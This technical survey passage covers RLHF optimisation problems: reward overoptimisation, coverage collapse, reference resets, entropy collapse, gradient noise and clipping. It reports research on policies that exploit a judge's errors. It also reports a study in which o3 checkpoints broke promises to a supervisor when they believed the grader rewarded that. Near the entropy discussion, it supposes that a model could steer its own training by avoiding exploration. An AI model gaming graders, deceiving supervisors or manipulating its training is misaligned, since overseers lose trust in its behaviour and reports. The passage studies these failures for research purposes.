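Gradient regularisation did best at every model size, outperforming the KL penalty by 1.6 percentage points on the two smaller models and 6.4 on the largest. The 1.5B figures cover three pipelines, each with its own SFT model and reward model. The advantage was clearest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate of the three reward models, reference resets did slightly better.

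The gap was wider on grade-school mathematics with a language model as the judge. This setting is not strictly RLHF, but its reward is similarly fallible. Without a penalty, the 1.5B policy learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In unpenalised runs with a 0.5B policy, the gradient's norm grew as the policy began to exploit the judge's errors, so it could serve as a warning sign that takes little compute to measure.

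The theory covers policies with continuous, normally distributed actions, not tokens, and the experiments use models of at most 3 billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues (2026) also warn that a reward model may be wrong across broad regions. The method could then steer the policy into those regions, where the small gradient would look like a sign that the reward is reliable.

### Policies that learn to follow the grader

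Long optimisation may also teach a policy to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other implied the reverse.

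The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives results for a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second, compared with 40% and 24% for an early checkpoint. This was not an RLHF experiment, but the researchers count reward models as graders too. If RLHF has the same effect, early stopping becomes less dependable, because a policy that has learned to satisfy graders may also satisfy the outside judge meant to reveal overoptimisation.

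## How training can lose good responses it once could produce

Training can make the best responses rarer even when the reward ranks every response correctly. A policy gradient learns only from responses the policy still produces, so if the policy stops producing the best ones, training can later stall, even though the starting model could write them.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the loss with a quantity called coverage. For one prompt, coverage is the expected number of samples needed to see a response with the highest reward. Over many prompts it is the average:

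C = E[1 / π(best responses | x)]

A policy that writes a best response one time in five has a coverage of 5, and a smaller number is better. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If the policy has a coverage of 5 on 999 prompts but writes a best response to one other prompt one time in a million, the average over all 1,000 is about 1,005.

### One step that raises reward and loses coverage

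Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, each with its own logit. The expected reward is 0.04 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.634. One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 has these effects:

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Advantage | Gradient on logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.040 | +0.366 | +0.0146 | 0.038 |
| Runner-up | 0.9 | 0.660 | +0.266 | +0.1756 | 0.732 |
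| Useless | 0.0 | 0.300 | −0.634 | −0.1902 | 0.231 |

Expected reward rises from 0.634 to 0.696, but the probability of the best response falls. Its logit goes up, yet a softmax probability rises only if its logit gains more than the average, weighted by probability. That average is

0.04 × 0.0146 + 0.66 × 0.1756 − 0.30 × 0.1902 = 0.0594

The best response gains only 0.0146 in probability. It has the largest advantage, but the runner-up is 16.5 times as likely and gains most of the probability that the useless response loses.

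If training continues, the probability of the best response drops to about 0.7% after roughly 400 steps. By then, coverage has worsened from 25 to about 140, while expected reward has climbed to 0.90. The best response takes more than a thousand further steps to become the most likely one, and the reward curve looks flat for most of that time.

### The coverage-collapse theorem

The slow three-choice run described earlier began with the best choice at a probability of only 1%. Huang and colleagues prove that a good start does not prevent the problem. They construct a single prompt with the following responses, where ε is the shortfall in expected reward that still counts as success:

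| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε useless responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The starting model needs six samples on average to produce the best response. Training uses exact gradients, so sampling noise can't cause the failure. Each response has its own logit, so interference between responses can't cause it either. The learning rate α is fixed and can take any value up to 0.2.

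Training has two phases. At first, probability moves from the useless responses to the runner-up, and expected reward rises at every step. Meanwhile, coverage worsens from 6 to at least e^(1/(4√ε))/7. The policy then has to shift probability from the runner-up to a best response that it almost never writes. Reaching a shortfall of ε and staying there takes at least

- with a KL penalty towards the starting model: e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630α√ε) steps
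- with no penalty: 2e^(1/(16ε)) / (315α) steps

With α = 0.2, these formulas give the following minimums:

| Allowed shortfall ε | Coverage at its worst | Steps with a penalty | Steps without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 390 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 10 billion | 57 billion | over 10²⁶⁹ |

The numbers are huge only when very little reward is at stake. At ε = 0.0001, a policy stuck on the runner-up loses 0.0003 of reward, which is far below the error of any reward model. The theorem shows that convergence can be extremely slow, but not that RLHF often loses much quality this way. The loss would matter more if a reward model separated bad responses from acceptable ones but scored acceptable and excellent ones almost the same, because a tiny difference in proxy reward could then correspond to a large difference in quality.

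The delay is shorter when the gap between the rewards of the best response and the runner-up is larger. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which the runner-up earns 0.8 and the best response starts with a probability of 1/16. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, exact gradient ascent first reached an expected reward of 0.99 at step 7,364.

### Why a fixed reference is too weak or too strong

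In the constructed example, the KL penalty does little to prevent this loss, even though the starting model readily writes the best response. The penalised optimum must be within ε of the maximum reward, which here requires λ to be at most about 2.2ε. At ε = 0.001, making the best response a thousand times rarer than at the start changes its penalised reward by only 0.015. The penalty noticeably pulls the policy back only after most of the coverage is lost.

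A penalty strong enough to prevent the loss of good responses also limits the expected reward. With λ = 1, the penalised optimum in this example has an expected reward of only 0.73, because the useless responses still have more than a quarter of the probability.

The usual penalty can be small even when the policy has lost a good response, because it averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses and so leaves out any response the policy has stopped writing. Suppose the reference model gives the best response with probability 1/6. A policy that never wrote that response but otherwise matched the reference model would have a divergence of only −ln(1 − 1/6), or 0.18. The reverse divergence, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses, would be infinite. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) proposes switching to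 the reverse divergence because the usual penalty also discourages responses that the reference model rarely gives.

### How reference resets work

Huang and colleagues instead keep the usual penalty and move its reference. Their procedure, approximate policy mirror descent, repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current policy and use the copy as the reference model.
2. Train with a strong penalty for drifting from this copy, until the policy is close to the penalised optimum.
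3. Take the result as the current policy and return to step 1.

With a strong penalty, each round has a nearby target that is easy to reach, and the small improvements accumulate. Write η for 1/λ. By the closed-form solution from the previous section, an exactly solved round multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηr) and rescales. After t rounds the policy is

π_t(y) ∝ π_base(y) · e^(tηr(y))

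This is also the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of λ/t, so resets reach the same optimum more safely. The best response has the largest multiplier in every round, however rare it is, so coverage never worsens. In the three-response example, one exact round with λ = 1 raises the best response's probability from 0.040 to 0.054, whereas the plain gradient step lowered it. After 50 rounds, the probability is about 0.90.

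The shortfall after T exact rounds is at most

log(C_base) / (ηT)

where C_base is the starting model's coverage. With λ = 1 and 100 rounds, this is 0.018 for a coverage of 6 and 0.092 for a coverage of 10,000. A much worse starting model needs only a few times as many rounds.

Real training cannot solve each round exactly. Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same bound, with C_base doubled, if the divergence between each round's result and its target is at most

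1 / (64 · C_base · T² · log(eT))

Under this condition, every intermediate policy produces best responses at least half as often as the starting model on most prompts. The tolerance is very strict. With 100 rounds and a coverage of 6, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the guarantee then covers about 79% of prompts.

Resetting the reference too often makes the penalty ineffective. The penalty's gradient is zero when the policy and reference are identical, so resetting after every step would be the same as having no penalty. In the team's own example, which used exact gradients on one prompt, the policy reached a reward of 0.99 in 7,364 steps with a fixed reference, 2,911 with resets every 100 steps, and 520 with resets every 10 steps. Huang and colleagues note that language-model training commonly takes only one to four gradient steps in the inner loop, which may be too few to come close to each target.

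### PPO, GRPO and the Kimi methods with resets

The theory covers simplified versions of several training methods. PPO-NoClip represents PPO and GRPO without clipping, and PPO-Lite adds the clipping back. Both use raw rewards instead of advantages.

The squared-loss methods do not climb the penalised objective directly. At the target of each round, λ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) equals the reward minus a constant for the prompt, so these methods fit one to the other by minimising

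[λ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (r(y) − b)]²

averaged over responses from π_t. Moonshot AI used losses of this form to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, with the average reward as b. That choice is slightly too low and pulls the policy towards π_t, so the theory calls for a stronger penalty to keep the error small. KimiPO-Norm estimates the correct constant from extra samples. Rebel-OnPolicy compares two responses to the same prompt, which cancels the constant.

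The table shows how the guaranteed cost of reaching a shortfall of ε grows, leaving out logarithms and other factors.

| Method | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite | no general bound | 1/ε³ |
| KimiPO (average reward as constant) | 1/ε^3.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |
| KimiPO-Norm | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

For PPO-NoClip and Rebel-OnPolicy, the bound is also proportional to C_base. All these bounds grow polynomially, whereas with a fixed reference the growth can be exponential. Sampling fresh responses is not enough to get this benefit. Online versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, sample from the current policy but usually keep the starting model as the reference. They therefore have the same optimum and the same weakness as the fixed penalty.

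Apart from the sample bound for PPO-Lite, the guarantees assume a softmax policy and a reward that are both linear in the same fixed features. In a real language model, training changes the features too. The theory also treats a whole response as one choice. Huang and colleagues did not train any language models.

The definition of coverage is awkward for RLHF because a reward model gives continuous scores, so the "best" response to a prompt may be a single string that the model overrates. Huang and colleagues also prove a version of their result that measures performance against any chosen policy. This suits RLHF better because the chosen policy can be one that reliably writes good responses.

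### What Best-of-N costs by comparison

Best-of-N sampling cannot lose coverage because it always draws from the starting model. In the theorem's example, 26 samples have a 99% chance of including the best response. For any set of prompts, the probability of missing a best response is at most C_base/N, where C_base is the starting model's coverage, so 600 samples are enough to keep this probability at or below 1% when coverage is 6.

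To reach a shortfall of ε, Best-of-N needs about C_base/ε samples for each prompt, while PPO-NoClip's guarantee is proportional to C_base/ε³ for the whole of training. Best-of-N takes less computation for a few prompts, but it has to sample again for every answer. Developers can also fine-tune on the selected responses, which Huang and colleagues note has similar guarantees. Both approaches use the proxy reward to select responses, so they pass on its errors.

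### Resets in long training runs

Developers used resets before this theory existed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, a method for prolonged training on tasks with checkable answers. According to the survey, standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because divergence from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's state.

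*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the same technique in detail. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs, using GRPO with λ = 0.0001, and reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, its scores on programming problems fell sharply. After a reset with the other settings unchanged, validation scores continued to rise. The final model gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, although part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

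These runs show that resets can restart stalled training, but they are weak evidence for the coverage theory. The penalty was thousands of times weaker than the theoretical recommendation, and clearing the optimiser's state may have helped on its own. Several later resets also coincided with other changes, such as new data or more responses per prompt. The team did not measure whether good responses had become rare before a reset and more common after it.

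Resets carry an extra risk in RLHF, because a fixed reference also keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. Ten rounds of exact optimisation at λ = 1, with resets between them, have the same target as a single fixed penalty of 0.1. In the AlpacaFarm comparison described earlier, periodic resets beat an ordinary KL penalty only for the smallest policy. Resetting may be safer just after the reward model has been retrained on the policy's recent responses. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek used this schedule to train DeepSeekMath, its 2024 mathematics model.

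### Responses the starting model almost never gives

Preserving coverage does not help if the starting model had almost none. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies this case with a model that writes N tokens, each chosen from k options. Only one sequence is correct, and the model earns a reward of 1 for that sequence and 0 for any other. Uniform guessing therefore succeeds with probability k^(−N).

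If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of reward queries (checks of a single response) needed to reduce the error to ε is roughly proportional to 1/α + 1/ε. Prompts on which the model succeeds 1% of the time are manageable because 1/α is only 100.

The average error over all prompts depends on the hardest ones. The likelihood quantile at ε is the value that the starting model's probability of answering correctly falls below on a share ε of the prompts. Reducing the error below ε takes a number of queries proportional to one over this quantile. If the starting model is no better than guessing on 5% of prompts, getting the error clearly below 5% can take on the order of k^N queries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier. They prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with access to the same starting model and the same kind of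 reward can avoid it. More efficient pretraining cannot avoid it either, because any pretraining method can leave the quantile at k^(−N) if there are too few labelled examples to reach an error of ε directly.

With rewards for intermediate steps, the number of attempts needed no longer grows exponentially with the length of the response. Suppose a checker can confirm after every token whether the response is correct so far. The learner tries options for the first token until one passes, keeps it and moves on to the next. With 10 options and 20 tokens, this takes about 10 × 20 = 200 attempts, compared with 10²⁰ possible complete sequences. The starting model now needs only a reasonable chance of choosing the next correct token, rather than of writing the whole answer.

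In a synthetic experiment with 128-token sequences and 32 options per token, four of the 32 groups of prompts had a correct answer whose starting probability was below 10⁻¹². None of these four groups improved after 4,000 training steps with rewards for the final outcome. Training with rewards for each token raised their average probability of success.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the likelihood quantile over most of the range, but both models had a quantile of zero on the hardest problems. This is only weak support for the theory, because the estimates used 64 responses per problem and would usually miss a success rate of one in a thousand.

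The barrier should be lower in RLHF than in this setting, because most open-ended prompts have many good responses and a reward model can score a partly good response above a bad one, so the policy can improve gradually. The barrier matters most when a response is good only if it combines several unusual choices. Step-by-step rewards would then help only if someone could judge unfinished responses reliably, and the theorem assumes a checker that makes no mistakes. Developers can also add missing responses through SFT, as a later section explains.

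### Entropy collapse in real runs

Coverage is hard to measure in a language model, so researchers usually track entropy, the average of −log p over the policy's choices of next token, where p is the probability the policy gives the chosen token. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it always makes the same choice. It often falls sharply early in reinforcement learning, a drop researchers call entropy collapse.

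Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that benchmark performance R followed entropy H closely in runs with no measures to preserve entropy:

R = b − a · e^H

The constants a and b are fitted to the runs. According to this formula, performance improves as entropy falls but cannot exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. The gains also shrink as entropy falls, with a drop from 1.0 to 0.9 adding 0.26a to performance and a drop from 0.1 to 0 adding only 0.11a.

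Cui and colleagues trace the decline in entropy to the covariance between the log-probability of a choice and the change in its logit. Entropy falls when training mostly strengthens choices that are already likely. In the three-response example, this imbalance also makes the best response rarer. The covariance there is 0.064, which predicts a fall in entropy of about the same size. The actual fall is 0.074, from 0.764 to 0.691, because the prediction is exact only for an infinitely small step.

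Their two remedies act only on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes those tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary in the documentation of the training library verl, gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
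| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When the baseline's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. *Scaling Up RL* found that a small KL penalty, a higher upper clipping limit and an entropy bonus that switches on below a target all slowed the loss of entropy. A higher sampling temperature only delayed it. *What Broke & Why* could not find a stable setting for a constant entropy bonus, but Clip-Cov held entropy within a steady range.

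But more entropy does not reliably mean better results. In *Scaling Up RL*, a tighter lower clipping limit raised entropy without improving performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods over longer runs and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter policy still scored 71.0% on a mathematics benchmark. A policy of the same size trained with Clip-Cov still scored 60.8% at step 3,600, but it scored 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit. Once nearly all of them failed, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

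These results come from mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and a policy can safely settle on one method. They show how policy-gradient updates concentrate probability, but the best level of entropy may be quite different for open-ended writing.

### Variety in wording and variety in meaning

Entropy also misses losses that matter in RLHF, because a policy can vary its wording while giving the same answer each time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed models through their training stages. On creative-writing prompts, one model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On grade-school mathematics, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity in one line of models, the largest loss from any stage other than SFT, but it was not always the main cause of lost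 diversity.

*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studied RLHF for flow-based image generators, which turn random noise into an image step by step. The variety of the images fell during training, and so did the spread of rewards that the policy gradient depends on. The noise schedule fixes the policy's entropy, so an entropy bonus could not have prevented this.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such losses to the objective, since maximising expected reward does not favour keeping several good outcomes. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the three-response example, the policy would produce the best response about 53% of the time and the runner-up about 47%. Applying this to RLHF would require choosing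 a zero point, because reward-model scores have no fixed zero and the proportions depend on where it is set.

A more direct check is to draw the same number of responses from the starting model and the current policy, and have an independent judge compare the best from each. If the judge prefers the starting model's best responses, training has probably lost something useful, whatever the entropy curve looks like. A sufficiently capable model could also limit its own exploration by avoiding responses it expects training to reinforce.

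## Noise from sampling, long responses and reused batches

Each update estimates the policy gradient from a small sample of responses. The random error in the estimate, called gradient noise, can hide a small gradient even when the reward is accurate and the policy still produces good responses. Long responses add to the noise because a single score is used to adjust hundreds of tokens. Reusing a batch after the policy has changed introduces further errors.

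### How the error falls with more samples

Averaging n independent samples leaves the expected gradient unchanged and divides the variance of the estimate by n, as *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) notes for a single prompt. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Learning depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the gradient estimate. *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that when this ratio is close to zero, the expected improvement from a single update is almost zero too. On a smooth objective with the best possible step size, a noisy step's guaranteed gain is that of an exact step multiplied by SNR/(1 + SNR). At an SNR of 0.01, a noisy step makes about 1% of the progress of an exact one, and the best learning rate is also about a hundred times smaller.

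When a good response is rare, its gradient is small and has a poor signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose one response earns 1, all others earn 0, and the policy produces the good one with probability p. The gradient on its logit is p(1 − p), as shown earlier. With the true expected reward as the baseline, a one-sample estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) · |1 − 2p|.

| Probability of the good response | True gradient | Error of a one-sample estimate | Samples needed for the error to equal the gradient |
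|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | about 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.098 | 97 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | about 10,000 |

When good and bad responses are both common but the reward model scores them close together, the prompt's gradient and its sampling noise shrink together, so the ratio between them stays the same. But all prompts share the same weights, and the noise from the other prompts does not shrink. If one prompt contributes 0.001 to the gradient of some weight and the rest of the batch contributes an error of 0.05, the error determines which way that weight moves. Noise from the rest of the batch therefore overwhelms the smallest gradients first.

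Sampling noise can be large. *GradAlign* (2026) scored mathematics training problems by how well their gradients aligned with the gradient on a validation set, then repeated the scoring with fresh samples. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Developers rarely sample more than 32 responses per prompt in training and rely instead on averaging over many prompts.

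For a fixed number of responses, spreading them over more prompts gives a less noisy gradient. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) splits the variance into a part within prompts, W, and a part between prompts, B. With N responses in total and G for each prompt, the variance of the batch gradient is

(W + G · B) / N

If W is four times B, moving from one response per prompt to eight multiplies the variance by 2.4. In the paper's measurements, eight responses per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one, especially when the prompts came from several domains. But with only one response per prompt, there are no other responses to use as a baseline, so the paper's method instead predicts the expected reward from the policy's internal activations.

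### How the baselines of PPO, RLOO and GRPO compare

A baseline reduces noise only if it is close to the expected reward V. As Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, point out, the average squared difference between the reward and the baseline b is

reward variance + (b − V)²

when b does not depend on the sampled response. RLOO uses the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, which has a squared error of reward variance/(G − 1) on average. The squared advantages are therefore larger than with a perfect baseline by a factor of G/(G − 1). This doubles them with two responses per prompt but adds only 14% with eight.

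GRPO compares each response with a group mean that includes that response, which biases the gradient. Before division by the standard deviation, each GRPO advantage is (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, where G is the number of responses in the group. The expected gradient therefore has the same direction but is 50% smaller with two responses and 12.5% smaller with eight, which a higher learning rate can offset. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much weight each prompt gets, as described earlier.

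PPO relies more on its critic when κ is smaller. This reduces noise, but errors in the critic's later predictions bias the gradient estimate. With κ = 1, the estimate is unbiased because the critic's prediction at each step doesn't depend on the next token.

| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Critic's prediction at each token | Mean of the other responses | Mean of the whole group |
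| Bias | From critic errors when κ is below 1 | None | Shorter gradient, and prompts reweighted by the division |
| Noise | Depends on κ and the critic's accuracy | Highest with small groups | Same as RLOO relative to the gradient, before the division |
| Responses needed per prompt | One | At least two | At least two |
| Extra network in memory | Critic | None | None |

PPO can require four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Developers train the critic alongside the policy, so it also needs memory for gradients and Adam's running averages. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the memory saved by not having a critic as an advantage of RLOO.

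### Results with preference rewards

The case against using a critic in RLHF dates back to *Back to Basics*, by Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024). They trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on preference data for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and for helpful and harmless dialogue (HH). GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 1,000 test prompts with reference responses.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
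|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Critic with κ = 1 and no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

In separate PPO runs with Llama, Ahmadian and colleagues found that reward fell steadily as they lowered κ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Lowering κ reduces noise but adds bias, and here the added bias outweighed the benefit of less noise. They attribute this to pretraining and SFT, after which a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so gradient estimates are less noisy than when an agent learns from scratch.

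The largest gap in the table probably has another cause. PPO's responses on HH with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests the PPO run failed in a way that better tuning might have prevented. RLOO also used more samples per prompt than PPO.

More recent comparisons on preference rewards mostly pit methods without a critic against each other. Zeng and colleagues replaced RLOO's baseline with a weighted average of the prompt's mean reward and the mean over the whole batch. For a large batch, the best weight on the batch mean is

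v / (v + s)

where v is the average reward variance divided by G − 1, and s is the variance of expected reward between prompts. The batch mean gets more weight when groups are small or when prompts have similar expected rewards. Both means leave out the response being judged, so the gradient stays unbiased.

The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 179,000 prompts:

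| | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| RLOO | 55.3% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Combined baseline | 56.7% | 7.4% | 23.4% |

The better baseline added 1.4 to 3.2 points. In four other experiments, it reduced gradient variance by 11% to 67% compared with RLOO. On grade-school mathematics, it beat the best of five other baselines by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, averaged over five runs.

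The benefit depends on the reward model. In the Pythia experiment described earlier, differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the ground-truth reward. With four responses per prompt, the best weight on the batch mean would be about 0.10, which would reduce the baseline's squared error by only about 10%. For the reward model trained entirely on on-policy pairs, the best weight would be 0.36 and the error would fall by 36%.

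Another option is to replace the rewards in each group with their ranks, as *GOPO* (2026) does, so that an extreme score cannot dominate the update. With learned reward models and Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. GPT-5 preferred its responses to GRPO's only slightly more than half the time, so the main gain was speed. Like dividing by the standard deviation, ranking can turn a tiny scoring error into a sizeable update.

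### When every response in a group gets the same reward

If all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the group adds nothing to the reward gradient. For a reward of 0 or 1, a success probability of p and G samples, the chance of such a zero-variance group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that every response succeeds, and the second is the chance that every response fails.

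| Success probability p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The figures for 0.99 are the same as for 0.01. At either value, a group needs 69 responses to have an even chance of containing both a success and a failure.

Zero-variance groups do not bias RLOO. When the true gradient is small but non-zero, most groups can give an estimate of exactly zero, and the few informative groups give estimates large enough to keep the average correct in expectation. However, zero-variance groups waste computation and make the gradient estimate very noisy.

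Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient when they trained tool use with rule-based rewards. The share changed during training as the policy learned to solve more of the prompts on every attempt. The next section covers ways to filter and resample such prompts.

Developers can also restart generation when every response in a group fails. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this from a promising point partway through a failed response. The overall success probability, p, is an average over all possible openings, so some openings must be at least as good as the average. If restarting raises p from 0.01 to 0.1, the chance of a zero-variance group of eight falls from 92% to 43%. On six mathematics benchmarks, however, restarting alone raised average accuracy by only 0.9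 points over GRPO and lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.2 points. Most of the full method's 4.9-point gain in accuracy came from a separate reward for novel correct answers.

Exact ties occur mainly with binary or coarse rewards. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives continuous scores, so two different responses almost never tie, and counting zero-variance groups would wrongly suggest that every prompt is informative. The usual problem in RLHF is that score differences are small and noisy. When Reflection trained Beam with a generative reward model, scoring each response separately squeezed every group's scores into about a quarter of the reward range, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Using the logits of the reward model's preferences instead gave almost the maximum reward for slight or non-existent differences in quality. Asking the reward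 model for a verdict on pairs of responses worked better than either method.

### One score for hundreds of tokens

A reward model usually scores the complete response, and RLOO and GRPO apply the resulting advantage to every token. If one sentence in an otherwise good explanation is false, the update may make every sentence in the explanation less likely. The good sentences should regain probability because they also appear in responses that score well, but this takes many samples. Working out which parts of a response earned its reward is called credit assignment.

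A simple model shows how noisy gradient estimates can be for long responses. Suppose a response consists of 200 independent token choices, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the reward is the number of good tokens minus the number of bad ones. The true gradient on each good token's logit is 0.5. A one-sample estimate based on the total score has a standard deviation of about 7, because the other 199 choices also affect the score.

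| Feedback | Error of a one-sample estimate | Samples needed for the error to equal the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole response | 7.1 | 199 |
| One score for each 20-token sentence | 2.2 | 19 |
| One score for each token | 0 | 1 |

These gains depend on scoring each part of a response correctly. People usually compare whole responses, so any division of the score among sentences or tokens is an estimate, and errors in it can point the gradient in the wrong direction. PPO with a small κ, the version that did badly in the 2024 experiments, assigns credit to tokens through changes in the critic's predictions.

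Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide the reward first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. They replace each sentence with several variants and estimate its influence from the changes in the reward model's score. They use these estimates to give each sentence a positive share of the total reward. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens. The reward model stays the same.

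The team trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on a learned reward. GPT-4o-mini judged the new method's responses better than ordinary PPO's in 53.0% of comparisons and worse in 36.5%, with ties in the rest. With a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, the figures were 51.1% and 39.5%.

Training was more prone to early instability when the reward was divided only among tokens than when it was divided only among sentences, especially with high learning rates. It is less clear which level did more for the final quality. The full method beat the sentence-only version by 19 points and the token-only version by 7 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but by about 5 and 9 points when the separate reward model scored the responses.

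Two features of the method limit what these results show about noise. The final policy had drifted further from the reference model than ordinary PPO's, so some of its gain over PPO may come from that drift. The implementation also multiplies the advantage of the whole response by positive weights, so a good sentence in a response with a negative advantage is still discouraged, only less strongly if its weight is small. Scores that could be positive for one sentence and negative for another would address the problem more directly. The method also takes extra computation, mostly to score the altered sentences.

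### Importance ratios and clipping

Generating responses takes much longer than updating the weights in many RLHF systems, so PPO and GRPO usually make several updates with each batch. After the first update, the batch comes from an older policy μ, while the gradient should be an average over the current policy π. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its two probabilities:

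E_π[A ∇log π(y)] = E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y)) A ∇log π(y)]

These weights vary enormously for long responses, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If each of 200 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the response becomes about 52 times more likely. PPO and GRPO therefore weight each token by its own ratio and ignore changes in the other tokens' probabilities.

This approximation is accurate only while the two policies are close. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the approximate objective can overstate the improvement in reward by at most

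2 · R_max · T(T − 1) · D²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward, T is the response length, and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions. With 200 tokens, rewards between −1 and 1, and D = 0.001, the limit is 0.08. If D rises to 0.01, it is 8, which guarantees nothing.

Clipping keeps the policies close by ignoring some updates. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token stops receiving a gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2 if the response has a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 if the advantage is negative. In a theoretical analysis, Huang and colleagues find that clipping limits the extra sampling that large weights require but does not directly improve optimisation.

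The ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed, as an example from Qi and colleagues shows:

| | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
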